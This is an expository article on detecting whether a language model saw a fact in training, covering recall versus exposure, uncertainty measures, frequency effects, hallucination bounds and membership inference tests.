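# Detecting whether a language model has seen a fact in training: disagreement among ensemble members and other signs of unfamiliarity

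## What it means for a model to have seen a fact

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, its training data, to predict how a text continues. Without a search tool, a model answers questions using what its parameters retain from training, and its answers read much the same whether or not the training data contained the requested fact. A fluent but false or unsupported statement by a model is called a hallucination. Researchers have proposed several measurements that might show when a question asks for something the model did not learn.

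In an invented example, a user asks a model for the birthplace of a tennis champion with a dozen major titles, and then for the birthplace of Marit Halvorsen, who threw the javelin for a small Norwegian club in the 1970s. The model names a town each time, with the same phrasing and no sign of doubt. Thousands of pages in the training data give the champion's birthplace, but none gives Halvorsen's.

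People say that a model "has seen" a fact to mean different things: that a certain text was in the training data, that the fact was there in some wording, that the model can recall the fact, or that its answer is true. Some of these can be true when others are false.

### Text, fact, recall and truth

Whether a text was in the training data depends on how close a match must be to count. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected sequences of 50 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When they also deleted approximate matches,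 the figure fell to about 1%. The exact filter had left near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments in the data, and some sequences were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them.

The same fact can be worded in many ways. An obituary, a results table and a club history can all give the same birthplace, for example. Exposure therefore covers whether a fact appears in the training data, in any wording, and how many times. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, make a similar distinction between two kinds of memorization in models. Verbatim memorization means reproducing an exact training sequence. Factual memorization means getting the content right in new words, which they test with questions about facts that appeared in training only inside documents. In their experiments, the conditions that favoured one did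 not always favour the other.

A model can see a fact in training and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it. Two of these run in the reverse direction, such as asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. This gap was larger for facts from rarely visited pages. The training data of these models is not public, so these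 findings rest on the models' behaviour. A model might complete a passage by inferring the fact instead of having stored it, although the researchers tried to choose facts that the preceding text does not give away.

A model can also give a correct answer without recalling the fact. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may continue with "Sweden" because it stored that fact about the author, or because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, that other researchers had used to work out where a model stores facts. They judged 510 of them likely to rest on surface cues, and 365 unlikely to be memorized because the subjects were so obscure. *E-BERT* (2019) had already raised this concern, using the French actor Jean Marais as an example.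 If a model treats "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name, a correct answer about his language is poor evidence that it holds any fact about him. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses this kind of guessing deliberately. It prompts a model to recall famous people with a particular name and, if the model produces nobody, has it predict a nationality from the name's linguistic and cultural features alone.

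A model can accurately recall a statement from its training data and still give a false answer, because large corpora contain errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists copying these errors as a cause of false answers separate from missing knowledge. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models also memorize false statements they generated themselves earlier in the same training run.

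Crossing exposure with truth gives four cases, here for the two invented athletes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The data contained the claim | The model gives the champion's birthplace, which thousands of pages state. | A widely copied fan page places the champion's birth in the capital, and the model repeats the error. |
| The data did not contain the claim | Asked for Halvorsen's country of birth, the model infers Norway from her name and club, correctly. | Asked for her town of birth, the model names Bergen. She came from a village near Tromsø. |

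Failures of recall belong in the upper right cell along with learned falsehoods, because the data held the truth and the model produced something else. How many answers land in the lower left cell depends heavily on the type of question. Countries and languages are easy to guess from a name, but birthdays are hard to guess because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their standard example of a fact with no pattern to learn. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Calderon and colleagues had screened out guessable facts, and a model answered all the questions about a fact correctly without written-out reasoning, despite failing the encoding test, in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

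A familiarity signal is any measurement of a model that tends to differ between subjects that appeared often in its training data and subjects that appeared rarely or never. At best, such a signal separates the rows of the table, but detecting hallucinations requires separating the columns. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating success at one as success at the other.

### Probability, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

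The most direct measurement uses the probabilities that the model assigns at each step to every token that could come next. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) gives examples from BERT-large, a Google model that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model scored Rome and Florence at −1.8 each and Naples at −1.9. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to about 17%, 17% and 15%. The correct answer is Florence. For the place where another composer, Adolphe Adam, died, the model gave the correct answer, Paris, about 61% and the next most likely, London, 3%.

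Entropy condenses such a spread into one number. With *p* for the probability of each possible answer, it is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

measured in bits. Suppose a model considers just two towns. If it gives each of them 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for two answers. At 90% and 10% it falls to about 0.47 bits, and when one town gets everything it is zero. An open-ended answer complicates matters, because the model computes a fresh distribution at every token and can phrase the same answer in many ways.

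Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread across answers, but not why it is spread. If a company has two founders and a user asks for the name of one, a well-informed model could give each founder 50%, which is an entropy of 1 bit, without any gap in its knowledge. The same model could give 50% to each of two Norwegian towns when asked about Halvorsen, and that 1 bit would come entirely from ignorance. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It remains however much data there is, for instance because a question has several good answers. The second kind is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could remove. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained mostly on English that meets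 a language with little written material. Its uncertainty is epistemic, and text in that language would reduce it. They tie hallucination closely to epistemic uncertainty.

The entropy of a single model's prediction does not distinguish the two cases. One remedy is to compare the answers of an ensemble, a group of models given the same question. Separately trained members should each split their probability evenly between the two founders, but when asked about Halvorsen, each may give a different town the highest probability. Looking for a similar signal inside one model would take less compute. A mixture of experts is a network in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small component, the router, gives each expert a weight for the token and selects those that process it.

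### Unusual questions and missing facts

Out-of-distribution detection, an older line of research, tries to recognize inputs unlike those in the training data, such as a photograph of an airplane shown to a classifier that learned only cats and dogs. A question can resemble the training data even when the model has never seen its answer. The question about Halvorsen differs from the question about the champion only in the name, and the training data contains many questions of that form, but not the answer to this one. Conversely, a model may fail on an unusual question that takes no obscure fact to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, which they suggest few training texts ask. They therefore treat unusual prompts and missing knowledge as separate sources of error.

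Even for images, a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether an input is foreign. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier can therefore be unsure about an ambiguous but ordinary picture and confident about a foreign one. In one demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two overlapped, and a standard detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance level.

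That figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of detectors in this field. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a detector catches against the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake, as its threshold changes. The area under the curve equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. The dog detector scored slightly above 0.5. Li and colleagues also considered ensembles and larger models trained on more data, and concluded that neither fixes the mismatch between the two questions.

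Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, take the opposite position. They argue that choosing the next token is a classification task with the whole vocabulary as labels, so the tools of out-of-distribution detection should carry over with some modifications. One of their scores measures how far the model's internal state is from the point where a different token would become the most likely. On multiple-choice questions of common sense, with a small Llama model from Meta, this score detected wrong answers modestly better than perplexity, a measure based on the average token probability, with an AUROC of about 0.69 against 0.63. However, they define a hallucination as any incorrect response, and answering a common-sense question seldom depends on a fact missing from the training data. Their result therefore supports borrowing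 the tools but doesn't show that an unusual input and a missing fact are the same thing.

It has also become hard to say which inputs are unusual. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs blurred once models began to train on text from the whole web. Experimenters often get round this by treating one set of questions as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which tests routers that produce an uncertainty score, compares general science questions with questions from medicine and law and, for a smaller shift, with a different set of science questions. A detector can do well on the medical comparison by reacting to medical vocabulary, so success there would not mean that it could pick out the medical questions whose answers were missing from the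 training data.

### How researchers establish what the data contained

Testing any familiarity signal requires knowing which facts were in the model's training data. Most developers of leading models do not publish their data, so researchers have four main ways to establish this.

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a fact is to search its training corpus, if the whole corpus is open. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of the RedPajama corpus, leaving out its books, to count phrases quickly. They counted runs of one to five tokens from quiz questions and from the answers of a model trained on that corpus, and labelled an answer a hallucination if it didn't match a reference answer. For open quiz questions, the counts of the question's phrases separated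 right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, which was worse than using the average probability of the answer's tokens.

The counts may be a poor measure of exposure, so this result does not show that exposure hardly matters. A question that asks who wrote the *Communist Manifesto* and mentions its publication date breaks up into fragments such as "on Feb 21", which occur thousands of times in texts about other things. Five-token sequences were often missing from the corpus, even where the fact could well have been present in other words. Searching for exact wording is therefore much better at confirming that a text was present than that a fact was absent.

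A model whose training data ends in one year cannot have read about an event of the next, so dates can identify unseen facts without access to the data. Several benchmarks for membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, rely on this and compare, for example, Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023. But old and new pages also differ in their topics, names and phrasing, so a method may seem to detect whether a text was in the data when it is only detecting the text's date. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, measured this effect on OLMo 2, a model family with fully open training data. They first matched the seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where they could, for quality and date, and checked that a simple word-counting classifier with no access to the model did no better than chance.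 When they then mismatched the two groups on purpose, the AUROCs of the 15 methods that need no labelled examples shifted by up to 0.42, and none of the methods was robust. Dates also supply unseen facts only about recent events, so they cannot help with Halvorsen, whose career ended decades before any cutoff.

Invented names come closer to her case. Saynova and colleagues used a name generator to fill templates such as "[name] was born in", because no model can have memorized a fact about a person who does not exist. But a made-up name still has familiar parts. "Kye Ji-Su" suggests South Korea whether or not anyone has that name, so a model can answer confidently and consistently about a person who was not in its training data. An invented person also has no birthplace, so no answer can be correct, which leaves half of the table's bottom row empty.

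The fourth route is to train the model on chosen facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) continues a model's training on one part of a synthetic dataset, so that those facts become known, and withholds another part so that it stays unknown. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about fictional events. Their multiple-choice tests included only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents, which guards against lucky guesses. Fictional text made up 5% of each training batch and ordinary web text made up the rest, because at 50% and above the trained models seemed only to memorize the wording. Even so, some results suggested that the models had learned the general character of the fictional texts more than the individual facts in them.

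Insertion also lets an experimenter set the amount of exposure. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) inserts sentences about pairs of invented people and two institutions. The total number of sentences about each person stays fixed, while the share linking that person to one of the institutions rises from 5% to as much as 70%. At equal exposure, the model's preference between the two people stayed close to zero, as expected if nothing else in the setup favours either of them. The paper describes this as a controlled intervention, not a reconstruction of the unknown original corpus. The experiment inserts 4,000 sentences in a short burst at the end of training, whereas a little-known real person might appear only once or twice among trillions of tokens. A signal that works on facts learned in such a burst may therefore not work on facts learned in ordinary training.

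## How often a fact must appear before a model can recall it

The champion's birthplace appeared thousands of times in the training data, and Halvorsen's never appeared. Many facts fall in between, with anywhere from a handful of mentions to a few hundred. Across that range, a model's chance of answering correctly rises gradually with the number of mentions, so no particular number separates known facts from unknown ones.

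### Accuracy against the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made an early large-scale measurement of how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to each quiz question. They processed 2.1 terabytes of training data with software that links names in a text to encyclopedia entries, which took about three weeks. For the question of where Dante was born, they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

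On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the largest model in the open BLOOM family (176 billion parameters) correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

The counts only roughly measure how often a fact appears. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so ten counted documents may include only three or four that state the fact. Counting documents that contain both names still predicted accuracy better than counting documents that contain one. Among questions where the two names occurred together in fewer than five documents,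 the number of documents about the subject alone no longer correlated with accuracy. This suggests that frequent mentions of a person do not help a model much in recalling a fact that those mentions leave out.

Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already done poorly on them. The deletion removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training accordingly, so part of the drop may be because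 the second model was weaker overall.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how much models had been exposed to it, instead of searching the training data. They wrote PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and tested ten models. GPT-3, the largest, answered 35% correctly. Nearly all the benefit of size came from questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion 16%, and GPT-3 19%. Accuracy on questions that asked for a country showed no trend with popularity, probably because models could often guess the country from the subject's name.

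Mallen and colleagues found that larger models hardly improved on unpopular subjects, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as models grew, even on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Those questions may include facts much better documented than the least viewed subjects in PopQA. The improvement was also so slow that, if the trend continued, it would take a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters to reach human-level accuracy on rare facts, although the introduction to Kandpal and colleagues' paper gives 10¹⁵.

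### What newer measurements add

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for scholarly references, checked more than 8,900 of them automatically, and found that recall follows an S-shaped curve:

recall ≈ σ(*a* log *N* + *b* log *f* + *c*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *f* is how heavily the training data covers the topic, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Size and coverage together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94% within a single family. Under this formula, a larger model can reach the same recall with less coverage of a topic. The formula can't be used to calculate how many times a particular fact must appear, because *f* measures coverage of a topic rather than of an individual reference.

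The 2025 paper *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested OLMo, a model family with public training data, at successive points in training. It found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency in that data strongly predicted recall across languages. The relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger later.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps two counts for each subject, one for mentions under any name and one for the particular name used in the question. It excludes subjects with a count of zero, because a zero may only mean that the software missed the name. Kandpal and colleagues discarded zeros for the same reason. Both analyses therefore omit facts that the model never saw.

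*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear effect of frequency when a reasoning version of OLMo 3 answered questions about documents it was given. The study replaced the real names in the documents with fictitious ones. If the model had been relying on its memory of the real names, accuracy should have fallen most for documents full of frequent names. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. The study did not test recall directly, and it averaged name counts over whole documents instead of counting facts, so it is weak evidence against the recall curves.

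Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the main difficulty for the strongest recent models is now recalling facts, especially those from rarely visited pages, rather than storing them.

### Stored in one form, missing in another

Experiments with invented people show that a model can see a fact repeatedly and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, generated biographies of 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew nearly all of these at random, so a model could not infer them from a name. Apart from the birth date, each attribute had between 100 and 1,000 possible values, so a random guess would rarely be right.

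The researchers then varied how the training text presented each person. In one version, each person had a single six-sentence biography. In another, each had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentence order. After training, they asked the model questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023) reports that the model answered 9.7% correctly with one biography per person and 96.6% with five varied ones. Wording and order changed together, so these figures do not show which matters more.

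A model trained on only one fixed text about a person can learn to predict the employer from the four preceding sentences without connecting it to the person's name. It may then fail to answer a question that includes the name but not those sentences. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of biographies, describes varied wording as crucial for acquiring knowledge instead of memorizing text.

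How often a fact appears is therefore separate from how many ways it is worded. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) counts each time a model sees a fact in training as one exposure, whatever the wording. With 50 templates for each of the six attributes, and the sentences in any order, one person can have about 11 trillion different biographies, so 1,000 exposures need not repeat a text. On the web, ten sites might copy the same club history that mentions Halvorsen's birthplace, which would give the fact ten exposures but only one wording.

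Recall also depends on the order in which the training text presents a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on statements about fictitious celebrities. Some celebrities appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the researchers gave a model the second half of such a statement and asked for the first, the correct answer was no more likely than random words. Each description fitted only one person, so ambiguity in the question does not explain the failure.

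More training data does not necessarily solve this. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that models still fail on reversed questions after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few items are very common and most are rare, because a rare fact has few chances to appear in both directions. They propose training on each text a second time with its words in reverse order but names kept intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of compute.

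The training method also affects whether a model can recall a fact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict text from left to right, with GLM, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. On one task that asked for facts in the opposite order from training, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama was never right. So a model's failure on one question is poor evidence that its training data lacked the fact.

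### The share of facts seen exactly once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a minimum error rate for a base model on arbitrary facts, even if the model remembers everything it saw in training. Arbitrary facts are those nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A base model has finished its initial training on text but not the later training that turns it into an assistant.

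The first step in the argument is to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. If we remove one statement at random from all the statements of arbitrary facts in the data, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of statements whose fact appears exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will contain a new fact. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

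A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to language models. A model is calibrated if the facts it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that probability in real text. If 20% of future statements will contain facts absent from the training data, a calibrated model must give roughly 20% or more of its probability to statements it has not seen. Far more of these statements are false than true, and the model cannot distinguish between them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

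Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts an answer if the model gives it more than a set probability. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of true answers and random wrong ones. If a person's birthday is absent from the data, one could pick the true date at random after training without changing the model, so on such people the classifier can do no better, on average, than a coin toss. It therefore errs on at least about half of the unseen cases. Since the model's error rate in generating answers is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, it is at least about as high as the share of unseen cases.

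For *N* training examples, their bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data, *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibration.

As an invented example, suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays. It states the birthdays of 20 million people once each and those of a million better-known people 80 times each. Then *s* is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%, even though 95% of the people appear only once. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong birthday in at least 18% of its responses to questions drawn from the same source. If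 *δ* were 5 percentage points, the minimum would fall to 13%.

The bound is also close to the best achievable. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated procedure that memorizes every birthday in the data and picks a date at random for everyone else. In this example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

That procedure answers correctly about all 20 million people who appear once, and errs only about people who do not appear. The number of facts seen once helps to estimate how many others the data missed, but the theorem does not imply that a model will get the facts seen once wrong. Real models forget much more than this ideal one. BLOOM, for example, missed three quarters of the questions with about ten relevant documents. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times, such as the details of published articles, and suggest limited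 model capacity as one possible cause. Larger models recalled references better in Smith and colleagues' study, which fits that explanation.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. Both versions assume that the training text contains no false statements and that its examples are independent draws from a source that does not change. The 2025 version also assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from equally likely options and written in only one way. Birthdays come close to this, but birthplaces do not, because a name can hint at them. The 2023 version assumes that unseen statements are about equally probable. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without part of this assumption, the guarantee weakens as the corpus grows and eventually guarantees nothing. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied the relationship in trained models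 and found that its coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data. They treat it as a qualitative pattern, so the 18% above is not a forecast for a real system.

A model that is allowed to abstain can also avoid hallucinating without contradicting the theorem. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and declines all others. The bound doesn't apply to either because they are not calibrated. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough, because a calibrated model would say it about as often as it appears in the text and guess the rest of the time.

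Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in the later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Their example comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini had slightly lower accuracy but made far fewer errors, because it often declined to answer. A model needs some signal of which answers it lacks to abstain only where it should.

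### A yes or no about a matter of degree

A detector that decides whether to trust or flag an answer would still make many mistakes even if it had the exact number of relevant training documents for each question. Suppose half the questions put to BLOOM have 10 relevant documents each and an accuracy of 25%, and the other half have 10,000 each and an accuracy of 55%. The document count would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.66, because nearly half of the answers about well-documented facts would be wrong and a quarter of those about poorly documented facts would be right.

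The best cutoff also depends on the model. Under Smith and colleagues' formula, a large model can have good recall at a level of coverage that gives poor recall in a small one, so a threshold set on the small model would flag too many of the large model's answers. Within a single model, recall can differ between two facts with the same number of mentions because one appeared in several wordings and the other in only one.

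The choice of test questions can hide how recall varies with frequency. A test that compares celebrities with invented people covers only the two ends of the frequency range, where even a crude signal may separate the groups well. A high AUROC on that test is weak evidence that the signal works for people with five or fifty mentions, about whom the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

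## Testing whether a text was in the training data

How often a fact appeared in training affects whether a model can recall it, but for most models nobody outside the company can count. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The idea comes from genomics, and Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied it to classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Some of those classifiers were trained on hospital discharge records, where just learning that a person's record was in the data reveals something private. Because of this concern with privacy, researchers call the tests attacks.

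### Low loss as a sign of exposure

Training raises the probability that a model gives to each token of a training text, given the tokens before it. The average loss measures how improbable the model finds a text *x* of *n* tokens:

L(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*)

Training minimizes a model's loss on its training data, so a text with a low loss is, on average, more likely to have been in that data (*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, 2021). The simplest test is to choose a threshold and label every text with a loss below it as seen.

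Suppose a model trains on an obituary containing the sentence "Halvorsen was born near Tromsø." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the sentence has six. The probabilities below are made up, and, for simplicity, training changes only one of them.

| Token | Probability before | −ln *p* | Probability after | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
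| born | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| near | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Tromsø | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Average loss** | | **2.46** | | **2.07** |

A threshold of 2.25 would classify the sentence correctly both times. But if the model gives the six words "He was born in New York" probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.05, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.95, their average loss is 1.49, so the test would label the sentence as seen even if it had never appeared in training. In their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, Wu and Cao (2025) say the method's weakness is that a good model also predicts unseen text well, which produces false positives.

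Several variants try to allow for how predictable a text is in itself. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, list the common ones. In each, a lower score points towards exposure:

- Loss relative to a reference model: L(*x*) − L_ref(*x*)
- Loss divided by compressed length: L(*x*) / zlib(*x*)
- Min-K%: −(1/|*S*|) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*), summed over *S*, the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

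The reference model is a second language model that has not seen the text. If it gives the Halvorsen sentence a loss of 2.46, the difference after training is −0.38. Both models give the New York sentence a loss of 1.49, so the difference is zero, and the method correctly ranks the Halvorsen sentence as more likely to have been in the training data. The method needs a reference model that resembles the target but never saw the text, and Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* that it is hard to be sure of having one.

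Zlib is a file-compression library, and zlib(*x*) is the size of the text after compression. A song lyric that repeats its refrain twenty times has a low loss because the repetitions are easy to predict. It also compresses to a small size, so dividing by that size raises the score.

Min-K% averages the loss over only the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, on the assumption that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable ones. With K set to 33, it uses two of the six tokens. Before training, these are "Halvorsen" and "Tromsø", and the score is (4.61 + 3.91)/2 = 4.26. After training, they are "Halvorsen" and "near", and the score falls to 3.80. The New York sentence scores lower still, at 2.65, so on these numbers Min-K% makes the same mistake as the plain loss.

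### Models trained with and without the text

All of these scores stand in for a number that nobody can observe on a single model, which is the loss the model would have had if the text had been missing from its training. The cleanest definition of an effect of exposure uses that number directly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text as

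mem(*x*) = average of M(*x*) over models trained with *x* − average of M(*x*) over models trained without *x*

where M is the share of the text's tokens that a model predicts correctly. They did not need a new model for every text. For each of three datasets they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not.

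An announcement in all capital letters scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. An article on new share options in one company scored only 0.04, because a website had published almost the same article about many other companies, and models learned the template from those. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

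A document can therefore get a low score even if its content was in the training data. The score measures how much one document added to the rest of the data, which is close to nothing for a well-known fact. If one of the thousands of pages that give the tennis champion's birthplace were removed and the model retrained, it would predict that page about as well as before.

Membership inference uses the same comparison to test whether a text was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" to imitate the target model. Because the attacker chooses the shadow models' training data, they show how a model's output differs between records it was trained on and other records. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, makes this comparison separately for each text. It collects the losses on that text from models trained with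 it and models trained without it, fits a bell curve to each group, and checks which curve gives the target model's loss a higher probability.

This comparison is hard to run on leading models because it requires many training runs, and even one takes a large share of a developer's computing resources. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues used much smaller models, with about 112 million parameters. Approximating the comparison with models trained on other data brings back the problem of finding a suitable reference.

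*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs no retraining. The metric compares the probability of a training text's ending after its own beginning with the ending's average probability after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. A model may finish "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that placeholder name is common, and the comparison will show this. For the largest Llama and OPT models tested (both from Meta), 55 to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under earlier criteria were statistically common. In a test set whose sequences each occurred only once in training, the share was still around 40%.

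In a check on small models, with 50 text pairs and a retrained model for each, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. The agreement is imperfect because the score can be high even for a wording the model has never read, which matters when testing for facts. For example, "Paris" is far more probable after "The capital of France is" than after a random beginning, but a model could have learned that from many other sentences.

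### How well the strongest tests work

Weak results from tests that use little compute could mean that the tests are poor or that a single text leaves little trace in a large model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues set out to learn which in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They ran the compute-intensive attack at a scale nobody had tried, training over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. For most experiments they used 128 reference models per attack, since doubling that number improved the result by only 0.2%.

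Attacks worked poorly on models trained on each text once, as is usual in large training runs. The best AUROC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. Repeating texts made them easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues halved the dataset and trained a 44-million-parameter model on it twice, keeping total training equal, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect than texts used early, which suggests that models partly forget what they were trained on first.

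These conditions favour the attacker, who knew the target model's design and could train imitations of it on texts from the same pool. The figures are therefore a rough upper limit on how well tests that use less compute can do on similar models and data. The experiments covered only models of up to 1 billion parameters and general web text, so they don't establish a limit for larger models or other kinds of text.

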